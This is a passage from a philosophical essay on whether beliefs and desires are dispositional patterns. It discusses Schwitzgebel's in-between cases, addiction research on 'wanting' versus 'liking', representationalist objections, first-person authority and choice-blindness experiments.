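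Drayson also holds that the interface problem arises only for functionalists. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* disputes this by pointing out that Dennett himself treated different cases differently in 1969. He kept pain at the personal level, but he said that a reason is someone's real reason because an event with the same content is among the causes of her action, which sounds much more like Fodor. He also proposed replacing "aware" with two terms, one for information that a person can report and one for information that guides her but that she can't report. Both terms describe a whole person, but whether they apply depends on what happens inside her. Treating cases separately looks like the right approach to the interface problem, because discoveries about the brain may bear more on some everyday concepts than on others.

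### Symptoms with content

Psychiatrists have to decide how much of a disorder is a matter of what the patient thinks. In *Brain Disorders? Not Really* (2019), Denny Borsboom, Angélique Cramer and Annemarie Kalis argue that many disorders are networks of symptoms that cause one another. Worry keeps someone awake, lack of sleep tires her, and tiredness gives her more to worry about. If they are right, there may be no single fault in the brain that produces all the symptoms, the way a tumour produces headaches and blurred vision.

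Borsboom and colleagues add that many of these connections between symptoms depend on what the symptoms are about. Someone who fears germs washes her hands repeatedly, and someone who fears a gas leak keeps checking the cooker. To see why each fear leads to its own ritual, we have to know what the fear is about, which a description of brain chemistry leaves out. They suggest treating these symptom networks as real patterns in Dennett's sense.

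Their argument depends on disorders being networks, and the point about content could not establish the conclusion alone. Nineteenth-century doctors knew a disorder called general paralysis of the insane, in which many patients had delusions of great wealth or power. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the bacterium that causes syphilis in the brains of patients who had died of general paralysis. The content of the delusions helped to explain what patients said and did, but the disorder still had one physical cause. The infection could not, however, explain why one man thought he was an emperor and another a millionaire.

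Slors, Francken and Strijbos (2019), in *Intentional content in psychopathologies requires an expanded interpretivism*, accept that content helps to connect symptoms, but think its role in explaining them depends on varied practical and clinical know-how, not on causality or rationality. For example, a depressed man who thinks he is worthless may stop answering his friends' messages. He has no good reason to do so, but an experienced clinician, or a friend who has been depressed, will find it intelligible. Slors and colleagues conclude that interpretivists should expand their view to include this kind of understanding.

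This supports Stich's point that we understand many mistakes through our experience of people, and it weakens Davidson's argument. If we can make sense of someone through her beliefs even where she is not rational, the norms of rationality cannot be the only thing that separates personal explanations from physical ones. Clinicians also use facts about the body. A doctor who knows that an underactive thyroid can cause tiredness and low mood will order a blood test before concluding that a patient has lost interest in her work because she finds it pointless.

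### "Wanting" and "liking"

Psychologists disagree about how much everyday talk of motives explains. Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach complain that broad motives are "black boxes", which name the source of behaviour without showing how it works. Jurjako (2025) replies in *Higher-order motivational constructs as personal-level fictions* that this complaint does not clearly distinguish personal from subpersonal explanations. A motive can explain why a student reads all weekend even if nobody knows how her brain produces that motive. But research on addiction shows that learning how the brain produces a motive can change how we describe it.

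The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson study whether the same brain processes make an animal pursue a reward and enjoy it. They needed a measure of enjoyment that did not depend on pursuit, so they filmed rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. In the 1980s, dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, was widely thought to produce pleasure. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Robinson destroyed nearly all of it in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before.

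In a later experiment, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge (2000) raised dopamine activity instead:

1. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. In separate sessions, they learned that a cue meant free sugar was coming.
3. The researchers injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into a small region of the brain called the nucleus accumbens.
4. They gave the rats the lever without any sugar, and presented the cue from time to time.

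The cue made the rats press more. Amphetamine greatly increased this effect but did not increase the rats' facial reactions to sugar. Since pressing never produced sugar during the test, the extra pressing could not have come from the rats enjoying the sugar more.

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) gave rats a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth whenever a certain lever appeared. The rats disliked it and soon learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, though they had never tasted the salty water in that state.

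Berridge and Robinson call the pull that such cues exert "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". They propose that addictive drugs make the "wanting" system increasingly sensitive, so an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less. Some direct evidence in people comes from Andrew Evans and colleagues (2006), who studied patients with Parkinson's disease who took their dopamine medicine compulsively. The amount of dopamine a dose released in one part of the brain correlated with how much the patients said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they said they liked it.

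The main weakness in the animal evidence is the measure of liking. Rats lick their lips at sugar even after surgeons have disconnected the upper part of the brain, so the reaction could be a mere reflex. Berridge answers that changes in the upper brain still affect the reaction, and that it depends on the animal's condition as well as the taste. A rat that is short of salt licks its lips at salty water that would otherwise make it gape. Lip-licking is therefore a reasonable sign of how good something tastes to the rat, though not proof of what the rat feels.

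None of this contradicts the everyday concept of desire, which already allows for a smoker who says that she no longer enjoys cigarettes but still wants one. By putting "wanting" in quotation marks, Berridge and Robinson also distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which involves having a goal and usually expecting to be glad of reaching it. But the findings do count against a common assumption, that the strength of someone's craving shows how much she expects to enjoy the thing. They also give us a reason to divide desire into kinds, as Dennett divided awareness. (What this implies for respecting people's preferences is a separate question.)

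Researchers found this division by studying brains, but it also helps us interpret and predict people's behavior more accurately. If we credit a former drinker with one fixed desire for alcohol, we cannot explain why she sincerely refuses it all week and then gives in when she walks past her old pub. If we also credit her with a craving that such cues set off, we can predict when she will be at risk and explain why she takes another route home.

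### How much autonomy this leaves

Hornsby says that distinguishing the personal from the subpersonal level can protect us from eliminativism, because scientific findings do not threaten beliefs, which belong to the personal level. This claim is too strong. If physiologists discovered that nearly everything we regard as action was a reflex, like jerking a hand away from a hot stove, we would have to withdraw most of our explanations of what people do by their reasons. They have found nothing of the kind, but that is a fact about human beings and does not follow from the distinction.

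The way researchers study desire supports a more limited autonomy for personal-level explanation. Berridge and Robinson could recognise a brain process as "wanting" only because they had watched animals pursue food, cross a cage or press a lever. Researchers looking for the neural basis of craving likewise have to begin with people who crave something. They may find that what seemed to be one motive was two, or that a movement had no motive, but they need personal-level descriptions to identify what they are explaining. A science that replaced beliefs and desires, as Churchland hopes, would have to pick out what people do without first describing them as wanting anything.

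## Beliefs as dispositions, and cases of conflicting attitudes

The former drinker who refuses alcohol until she passes her old pub behaves partly like someone who wants to stay sober and partly like someone who doesn't. Dispositional accounts can describe her simply, because they hold that to believe or want something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as people who believe or want it typically do. A disposition concerns what would happen under certain conditions, so a vase is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Like interpretivists, dispositionalists look for beliefs in the pattern of what a person does and would do, not in a matching state in her head. Unlike most interpretivists, they don't define belief by what an interpreter would say or assume that the person is largely rational.

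### From thin ice to stereotypes

Gilbert Ryle described belief as a disposition in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, agree with others who say so and object when anyone denies it. She will also skate warily, shudder, picture accidents and warn other skaters. A single belief disposes her to do many kinds of things, including some that nobody else can observe.

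The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, developed Ryle's idea by distinguishing behavioural, cognitive and experiential dispositions. A woman who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet will go there if she wants to mix a Manhattan, conclude that she needn't stop at the shop for bourbon, and feel disappointed if she finds only rye. The dispositions people would regard as characteristic of a belief make up its stereotype, and someone has the belief if she fits the stereotype well enough.

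Behavior that doesn't fit a belief isn't always evidence against it. Harold may believe that the ice is thin and warn nobody, because he would love to see the other skaters fall in. There has to be a limit to such excuses, or we could attribute any belief to anybody and explain away all the evidence against it. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the attribution useless.

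Some people fit only part of a stereotype and have no good excuse. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, compares them to a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Neither "honest" nor "dishonest" describes her well, though we can say exactly when she lies. He thinks there are also in-between cases of belief, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person believes something or that she doesn't.

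Byrne's walker, who glimpsed a rabbit and soon forgot it, may be such a case. Schwitzgebel imagines meeting a man called Jerry at a party and forgetting his name within a minute. He would have answered correctly if asked for the name right away, but not later in the hotel lobby. Schwitzgebel hesitates to say there is a definite fact about whether he ever believed the man's name was Jerry. Byrne was sure the walker believed there was a rabbit ahead, but a dispositionalist can leave the matter open.

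### The glass floor, the closed bridge and the professor

Philosophers disagree about how to describe people whose reactions conflict with what they sincerely say. Aaron Zimmerman thinks such a person believes what she says but does not always act on it. Tamar Gendler agrees that she believes it, but adds that she has a conflicting "alief", an innate or habitual tendency to respond to how things appear. Aliefs are automatic, and evidence does not change them the way it changes beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks many of these people are in between believing and not believing what they say.

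The easiest case is Gendler's example of a visitor who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground, though he says the glass will hold and has walked out onto it. Schwitzgebel agrees that the visitor believes the floor is solid, because the trembling departs only slightly from the stereotype for that belief and does not affect the conclusions he draws. We can suppose that the visitor would let his children join him and would be astonished if the glass cracked. Zimmerman's description is therefore enough to settle what the visitor believes, and Gendler's explains why he trembles anyway.

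In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a driver named Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. On each of the next two mornings he heads for the bridge anyway. He doesn't allow extra time for the journey. He also fails to notice that his new route passes the dry cleaner's, and persuades his wife to collect the cleaning. An alief could explain why he takes the familiar turning. It explains the cleaning less well, because no habit is involved and he has only failed to draw a conclusion.

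Ben can naturally say afterwards both that he knew the bridge was closed and that he forgot. Schwitzgebel accepts both remarks and concludes that Ben knew it was closed without fully believing it, because knowledge may require only a capacity to respond correctly, while belief requires a tendency to do so. Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it, which counts against his conclusion. The conclusion also seems avoidable, since Ben would turn round at once if a passenger said the word "bridge". We can say instead that he believed it was closed but that this didn't come to mind.

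A reminder would not do the same for Juliet, a white philosophy professor. She has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, is convinced that the races are equally intelligent, and sincerely defends that view. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student says something insightful than when a white student does, and her bias affects her grading. If she sits on a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than she would for a white one. She may know all this about herself and want to change.

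Zimmerman says it would be strange to call Juliet ignorant of the truth about race, or to try to reform her with further arguments. Schwitzgebel can agree, because he thinks she knows the truth but doesn't fully believe it. Schwitzgebel also asks what two black students might say after Juliet has treated them unfairly. If one says that Juliet doesn't really think black people are as smart as white people, the student seems to be right, but on Zimmerman's view the student is mistaken.

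Schwitzgebel argues against Gendler that evidence changes habits too. When he starts using a new car park, he soon turns the correct way as he leaves his office. Juliet's sincere opinion, meanwhile, may owe as much to her politics as to the evidence. I find the hiring committee example more persuasive than either point. How much evidence someone demands before she accepts a conclusion is part of her reasoning, and calling it alief would exclude a good deal of thinking from belief.

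Two other proposals are weaker. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that Juliet switches between two beliefs, but then it is hard to say which one she has while mowing the lawn. David Hunter says that she believes the races are unequal and wishes she didn't, but this view gives no weight to her arguments and votes.

Schwitzgebel admits that his argument is partly practical. If we describe Juliet as a believer in equality who has lapses, we can all assume too comfortably that we live by what we say. This is a reason to use "belief" in a demanding sense, but it does not by itself show that we already do. He would reply that there is nothing more to settle, because he thinks there are only better and worse ways of describing people, given the facts and our values.

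### Rationality and stereotypes

Dennett and Schwitzgebel both explain belief in terms of patterns, but they test for it differently. Dennett asks what a person ought to believe in her circumstances and what it would be rational for her to do. Schwitzgebel asks whether she acts, thinks and feels as people expect of someone with that belief, and the responses they expect need not be rational.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, describes a man who believes he is God's gift to women. When women turn him down, he finds an excuse for them or quickly forgets. A rational person would learn from this, so Dennett's approach needs a special explanation of the man's belief. On Schwitzgebel's approach, making excuses is part of the stereotype for that belief and counts as evidence that he has it. Stich's complaint that Dennett cannot describe ordinary mistakes therefore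 does not apply to Schwitzgebel.

In Schwitzgebel's account, rationality still shapes many stereotypes, though it is not a condition of having beliefs. He says that people can work out a new stereotype on the spot, for instance for a nerdish love of squids. They will expect pictures of squids on the wall and an interest in squid news. They can form these expectations only because they can see what it would make sense for a squid-lover to do.

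The two also differ in that Dennett judges an interpretation by how well it predicts behaviour, whereas Schwitzgebel counts feelings and silent thoughts as part of the belief itself. Dennett attributes a belief as part of the best interpretation of the whole person, while Schwitzgebel can compare Juliet with one stereotype at a time. Her case also differs from Ella's, in which two complete interpretations fit equally well but make different predictions. Juliet's colleagues could agree on everything she would do and feel, and still find that neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" fits her.

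### Two beliefs in separate stores

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a version of Fodor's view that beliefs are inner representations. They call both Schwitzgebel and Dennett superficialists, and argue that scientists studying belief have found facts no superficial account can explain.

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, call the in-between cases Schwitzgebel's primary argument. To explain these cases, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that people keep beliefs in separate stores, which need not agree. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railroad ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He could believe all three because he never brought them together. Similarly, Juliet may have a belief that the races are equal, which she uses in speech and planning, and a racist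 belief that guides low-level behaviour such as crossing the street. Ben, in another of the cases, has the right belief but fails to retrieve it.

Schwitzgebel said that calling Juliet a believer in both propositions adds only confusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this description gives us information about how her mind works, and that experimenters can test claims about what people have stored. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but has to work out that there are fewer than 127, should take longer to agree to the second claim. The test is imperfect because, as they point out, retrieving an old password may take longer than working out that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush.

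This account fits Ben's case very well but is less convincing for Juliet's. Marking essays and choosing an office manager are slow, deliberate tasks, so they should draw on the store she uses for planning, yet her bias affects them too. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel calls this kind of difficulty the problem of causal specification. Anyone who identifies beliefs with representations has to say which representations produce the behavior, and positing two stores doesn't yet explain which one guides her marking.

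### Cards, dollars and doubtful sources

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite experimental evidence. In a classic 1956 study, people told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though both piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the inner representation. A person in the second group who sees a spade has to convert "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before she can act.

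A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different beliefs about the task, because they would describe it differently and look for different things. But this doesn't explain why one group is slower. To explain that, we need an account of how people process instructions, and one that includes inner representations is a good candidate.

Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had people turn knobs for no purpose, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Afterwards, the people paid $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough to justify the lie and $1 was not, so the people paid $1 relieved their discomfort at having lied for no good reason by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

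This explanation relies on conflicting beliefs causing discomfort, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take as a sign that a belief is a real inner state. People also change their rankings after choosing between two items they had ranked about equally, and this happens even in patients with amnesia who cannot form new conscious memories. Some of these changes may not be changes of mind, because the choice may show someone's original preference more accurately than the first ranking did. A dispositionalist would also want more evidence than a rating before agreeing that the $1 group believed the task was fun. People who believed that should also look forward to doing the task again and be surprised when others are bored by it.

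The "sleeper effect" seems to raise a different difficulty. People who reject a claim because its source is unreliable may find it more believable later, once they no longer connect it with the source. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say it is unclear why a disposition would grow stronger without being exercised. But dispositions often do. A rubber band left unused in a drawer grows more brittle. Something inside the band explains the change, as something in the brain presumably explains the sleeper effect, but brittleness is still a disposition.

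### Do dispositions explain anything?

Their deepest objection is that a disposition to act produces no action until some mental event triggers it, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. If dispositionalists say that whatever underlies the disposition is the real cause, they have to say what that is. Nobody has found a type of brain state that matches a particular belief, and if dispositionalists answer "mental representations", they seem to have conceded the argument.

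Brice Bantegnie's *Dispositionalism and Realism*, from the 2025 journal issue edited by Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, addresses this kind of worry in reply to Posłajko and Frances Egan. Egan had argued that "she quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" is plainly a causal explanation, like saying that a fire started because of faulty wiring. Bantegnie replies that "because" is often not causal, as when we say that seven is prime because only one and seven divide it. On his view, an action shows a belief but isn't caused by it, although other things can cause someone to acquire the belief. We can still use beliefs to predict what people will do, just as we can use sugar's solubility to predict that it will dissolve when stirred into water.

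Schwitzgebel makes a similar reply to Egan in the same issue, and in *Superficialism About Belief* he answers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. If psychologists define belief by the machinery they find in people, he says, they will have a science of human belief only. He imagines aliens who find plaid dungarees hideous. They recoil from them, refuse to buy them and think less of anyone who wears them, but they have a completely different kind of mind. If we had to call their state "schmelief", we would soon want a third word for what they share with us, and that word would be more useful than the other two. He adds that psychologists can study extraversion scientifically by describing how extraverts behave and feel.

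This seems right, though incomplete. Sugar and salt both dissolve in water, for different chemical reasons, and neither reason is what "soluble" means. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could therefore be right about how people store and change beliefs, and Schwitzgebel about what it takes to have a belief. But he has to leave much of the explaining to them. For example, his account doesn't predict that people will like a dull task more when they have been paid less to praise it.

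Bantegnie also proposes replacing Posłajko's test of whether beliefs are real with one in which psychologists find out whether the dispositions that make up a belief occur together in a lawlike way. If Schwitzgebel is right that how people live often doesn't match what they sincerely judge, many of our most important beliefs will do badly on this test, though beliefs about bourbon and bridges should do well.

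### A smoker who says she wants to quit

Schwitzgebel applies his account to desires and values as well as beliefs. For example, he says sincerely that he values his family over his work. But he leaves for the office early, thinks about philosophy on family holidays and is more elated by his own rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. His wife scolds him for this, and he admits that he is torn.

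Suppose a smoker sincerely says she wants to quit. The stereotype for wanting to quit includes turning down cigarettes, looking for help, feeling pleased after a day without smoking and regretting lapses. Her smoking is not decisive evidence that she doesn't want to quit, because a person can want to quit and also want a cigarette, whereas someone who believes that a bridge is closed should not also believe that it is open. Her craving may excuse her lapses, as Harold's malice excused his silence.

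How far cue-driven "wanting" excuses a smoker's lapses depends on how widely her behaviour departs from the stereotype of someone who wants to quit. Suppose she smokes only when she has a drink in her hand, then throws the rest of the packet away and books another appointment at the clinic. Like the visitor on the glass floor, she departs from the stereotype only in a narrow range of situations, so it is accurate to say that she wants to quit. The cue-driven "wanting" that Berridge and Robinson found can explain her lapses.

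Another smoker is just as sincere. She is ashamed to smoke in front of her children and is glad when her doctor raises the subject. But she buys cigarettes by the carton, chooses hotels where she can smoke, and feels relieved when the clinic cancels her appointment. A sudden craving doesn't explain decisions she makes calmly and weeks in advance. If we excused all of them, knowing that she wants to quit would hardly help us predict what she will do. On Schwitzgebel's account, she is somewhere between wanting to quit and not wanting to.

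There is no yes-or-no answer to whether the smoker wants to stop, because neither "yes" nor "no" accurately sums up what she would do, think and feel in various situations. Once we have described those dispositions, we have answered the question. It doesn't follow that she is hiding something, that a better brain scan would reveal what she really wants, or that her desire is lukewarm. She can say with tears in her eyes that she wants to stop, and Juliet can be certain that the races are equal, and both can still be in-between cases.

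People can still use the short answers when only part of the description matters. Her doctor, deciding whether to mention a new treatment, can rightly say that she wants to quit, because she will be glad to hear about it. Her sister, booking rooms for a family holiday, can rightly say that she doesn't, and ask for a balcony where she can smoke.

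## Knowing one's own desires

If a desire is a pattern in what someone does and would do, other people can find it. A smoker's sister can learn what the smoker wants by noticing how the smoker buys cigarettes and which hotels she books, and may see it more clearly than the smoker does. Yet when a passenger says she wants the window open, nobody asks how she knows. We presume that people are right when they sincerely say what they themselves believe or want, but not when they say what somebody else believes or wants. Philosophers call this presumption first-person authority, and interpretivists have to explain it without supposing that each of us can look at objects in our own minds that nobody else can see.

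Ryle thought self-knowledge needed little explanation, because we learn about ourselves in the same way we learn about other people, only with more opportunities to observe. Crispin Wright (1998), in *Self-knowledge*, accepts this for traits such as patience and conceit, since nobody else spends as much time with us as we do. But someone who says he hopes a noise will stop soon doesn't learn of that hope by observing himself.

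Wright calls the statements people make about their own minds without relying on evidence avowals. If someone understands the words "I have a headache" and says them sincerely, she has a headache. Avowals of belief and desire carry less authority, because people can deceive themselves, and we may discount what someone says she wants if we can't square it with what she does. But she can't lose this authority altogether. We may stop trusting anything she says about colours if her colour vision is poor, but we could not regard her as sincere, competent with words and chronically wrong about her hopes, beliefs and intentions, and still think she had any.

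Some statements about our own desires rest on evidence. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma learns that her friend Harriet is in love with Mr Knightley. The news upsets her, and after wondering why for a few minutes, she realises that she wants Mr Knightley to marry nobody but herself. Emma infers her desire from her reaction, as a friend might, and a real person could get this wrong. Wright argues that not all self-knowledge can be inferred this way, because Emma has to know that Harriet's news dismays her before she can interpret her dismay.

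### Davidson on speakers and hearers

It doesn't explain first-person authority to say that avowals need no evidence, since claims made without evidence are not usually more reliable than claims made with it. Davidson makes this point in "First Person Authority" (1984), an essay he reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He looks for the explanation in how people understand speech. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy" to a listener. His argument is roughly this:

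1. Speaker and listener both know that he holds the sentence true.
2. They both know that he knows what he means by it.
3. Anyone who knows that he holds the sentence true, and knows what he means by it, knows what he believes.
4. So he knows what he believes.
5. The listener has to work out what he means and may get it wrong, so she may not know what he believes.

The argument depends on the speaker's not being generally wrong about what he means. To show that he isn't, Davidson imagines a listener who, like his radical interpreter, has no language in common with the speaker. The best the speaker can do is use a limited stock of sounds consistently for things they can both see. His words then generally mean what he intends them to mean, and if he isn't consistent, the listener can't interpret him at all.

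This also deals with the Twin Earth worry that if an earthling wants water and her twin wants XYZ, and neither knows any chemistry, then neither knows what she wants. The same surroundings and history that determine what the earthling means by "water" also determine what she wants when she wants water. She can therefore say truly what she wants, though she couldn't tell the two liquids apart.

Davidson concentrates on belief, and his argument gives weaker support to the claim that people know their own desires. A smoker who buys cigarettes by the carton may sincerely say, "I want to quit." By Davidson's reasoning, she knows that she means quitting, not smoking less or changing brands, and she knows that she believes she wants to quit. But it doesn't follow that she wants to quit.

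Davidson also assumes that speaker and listener both know which sentences the speaker holds true. He says there must be an asymmetry here too, but leaves it out to avoid assuming what he is trying to explain. In *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, McCullagh (2002) objects that on Davidson's account an ordinary speaker could never lack self-knowledge, though we sometimes seem to be right in saying that someone does. Davidson does allow for such mistakes. He says attitudes are dispositions that show themselves in various ways over time, so other people's evidence can overturn what someone says about herself. But his argument doesn't explain when to expect such mistakes.

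### Commitment

The American philosopher Richard Moran explains people's authority about their own desires by the part they play in forming them. A woman asked whether she really wants to change jobs will normally think about the two jobs, rather than search herself for symptoms of wanting. If she learns that the new job involves heavier lifting and more dangerous fumes, she will probably stop wanting it. When she says that she wants to change jobs, she is announcing her conclusion, and others can ask her to defend it.

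Moran describes a patient in psychoanalysis who accepts, on her analyst's evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. When she thinks about that person, she finds nothing to feel betrayed about. She may be right about her feeling, but she knows of it only through evidence, as her analyst does. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer takes up another of Moran's examples, a person who observes everything in her own mind without error but can't influence any of it. She would never be wrong about what she wanted, but she would know it only as a telepath knows what a stranger wants.

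McGeer's own version of the view is more social. People hold each other to what they say about themselves, and children learn to make their words and deeds match by adjusting either one. If a woman tells her friends that she wants to learn French, they lend her French novels and ask about her classes. If she never opens a book, she can apologise, make an excuse, admit that she doesn't want to after all, or start studying. McGeer says that she has "maker's knowledge" of her desire, much as a cook knows what is for dinner without having to look for clues.

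In an example from Dennett, a man asks for baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The man might well object, but Dennett thinks people often have to answer similar questions. To get what they want, they have to say what it is, and that often means asking for something more specific than they had in mind. Someone who would have been happy with any white wine orders a lightly chilled Burgundy. Once he has ordered it, Dennett adds, he has an interest in getting exactly what he asked for, because he wants to be a man of his word.

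This suits interpretivism well. The pattern the woman's friends are trying to interpret includes what she will do after telling them what she wants, and telling them changes what she will do. She can therefore be a better guide to her desire than they are without having an inner view of it.

But commitment can't be the whole explanation. Hunger doesn't result from deliberation, yet we still take a child's word that he wants something to eat. People also commit themselves and then do nothing. The smoker with the cartons may have told her family every January that she wants to quit. McGeer can say that the smoker's authority weakens if she neither changes her behaviour nor retracts the claim, but then her authority depends on her behaviour eventually matching what she says.

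### Wright on the subject's own judgement

In his account of intention, Wright gives the person's own judgement a still larger role. According to Hossein Khani's *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, Wright holds that a person's best judgement about what she intends constitutes her intention. Her judgement is best when she understands the concepts, is paying attention and is not deceiving herself. The ideal judge is therefore the person herself in good conditions, rather than an outsider like Byrne's Ideal Interpreter. *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000) discusses a related view that Wright finds in Wittgenstein, on which a person's authority about her own mind is a basic rule for thinking about minds and does not come from her being better able to find out what is in it.

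The condition about self-deception is hard to state. If deceiving oneself just means being wrong about what one intends, Wright's account reduces to the claim that people are right unless they are wrong. He avoids this by presuming that a person is not deceiving herself unless there is strong evidence that she is.

That evidence would have to come largely from the rest of what she does, so her conduct can show that her judgement is wrong. Where her conduct leaves the matter open, her judgement can settle it. For example, a man who has neither bought a train ticket nor declined a wedding invitation may make it true that he intends to go by concluding that he does. This works less well for desires, since nobody comes to want coffee by judging that he wants it, although it works better for wants that are close to decisions, such as wanting the blue paint rather than the green.

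### Carruthers on interpreting ourselves

Peter Carruthers revived something close to Ryle's view in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He thinks people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others. This faculty receives what they see, hear and feel, along with their mental images and the words they say silently to themselves, but it has no direct access to most of their beliefs, desires and decisions. People have more evidence about themselves than about anyone else, and interpret it so quickly that they seem to be directly aware of what they want.

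Carruthers could say that Emma does not need to know directly that she is dismayed. She might work it out from a sinking feeling and the words "oh no" going through her head. His account would also explain why new concepts can improve self-knowledge. Mölder mentions Jolien Francken and Marc Slors's example of an addict who can describe his own experience more fully after learning about the neural mechanisms of addiction. A drinker who has learned to distinguish "wanting" from "liking" may recognise a craving he would once have taken for a wish to enjoy himself.

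Carruthers relies heavily on evidence that people sincerely give false explanations of what they do. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent preferred the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by features such as the knit or the weave, and nobody mentioned position. Such evidence is limited because it concerns a group. Position must have influenced some of the shoppers, but no particular shopper's explanation can be shown to be false.

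### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

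Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or at most 26 per cent if we count everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest of the time they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some gave reasons that did not apply to the face they had chosen, such as liking the woman's earrings. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call this method choice blindness and present it, in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work.

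Later experiments produced similar results with other choices, though detection rates varied. When the researchers secretly switched jams people had tasted or teas they had smelled, participants noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. Other groups have reported choice blindness in legal and financial settings. But researchers who measured participants' pupils have argued that people detect some swaps without saying so, and are less blind to their choices than the first experiments suggested.

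A swap can also change what people prefer afterwards. When Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose between the same faces again, participants were more likely to pick a face they had first rejected if the experimenter had passed it off as their choice. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political questionnaire, and participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, their opinions had still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those whom the researchers had asked to argue for the false answers.

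However, people can accept a swapped choice as their own and still keep their original preference. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* examined what people said after they failed to notice that an investment or pension choice was not their own. Of their responses, 20 per cent implied a significant change of preference, while 62 per cent were consistent with their original preference.

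### What the experiments leave standing

The experiments do little to weaken Davidson's argument. A man who says he likes a woman's earrings knows what he means. Davidson claims authority only for statements about present attitudes, and the man's clearest mistakes are about which photograph he picked a few seconds ago and why. By the time he says "I prefer this one," it may even be true.

These experiments count more heavily against Wright's account, if we extend it from intention to preference. The participants understood the question, were paying at least some attention and were deceived by someone else rather than by themselves. We could add a condition that nobody has misled the person about her own choices, but then her judgement would settle what she prefers only with the help of facts about what she did.

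Moran and McGeer can explain the later shifts. Participants took responsibility for a choice they thought was theirs, gave reasons for it, and then chose in line with those reasons, much as someone does after telling her friends that she wants to learn French. This explanation fits well with the larger shift among people who had argued for their supposed opinions. But that shift also shows that a person can commit herself to a desire and take responsibility for it even though it came from someone misinforming her about what she wanted before.

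Carruthers has the most natural explanation of the false reasons participants give. A participant sees the swapped photograph in her hand, infers that she chose it and looks for something attractive about it, as an observer would. This does not show that people always learn their desires by inference. If the photographs had not been swapped, she might have known her preference directly. The swaps show that people fall back on interpretation when they receive misleading evidence, and that they cannot reliably tell when they are doing so.

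People therefore have very little first-person authority about why they prefer one face, jam or pair of stockings to another, but more about what they want when the choice matters to them and has shaped many of their other actions. Wright points out that almost nobody could lack such authority entirely. People who notice a swap do not usually doubt their own preference. *Thinking and Intelligence* reports that most participants who detected one put it down to a technical error.

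Asking people what they want can measure a desire or partly create one, depending on how much of the pattern was there before the question. Suppose a waiter asks a man who has avoided mushrooms since childhood whether he would like some in his omelette. When the man says no, he is reporting a desire, and he would send the omelette back if it came with mushrooms, even if the waiter insisted that he had ordered them. If the waiter asks whether he wants two eggs or three, the man may have no preference until he hears himself say "two". If three arrived, he might well eat them and explain that he had been hungry.

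## What preference-respecting values refer to if desires are patterns

A waiter who leaves the mushrooms out of an omelette because the customer doesn't want them is following a minor moral rule, which makes sense only if customers want things. If eliminativists were right that nobody has ever wanted anything, this rule and many more important values would refer to nothing, just as a law protecting unicorns would protect no animals. Someone who thinks desires are patterns in what people do and would do can argue that neuroscientists could never discover that nobody has ever wanted anything. This argument is too strong, but a more careful version is defensible.

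### Welfare, consent and choice

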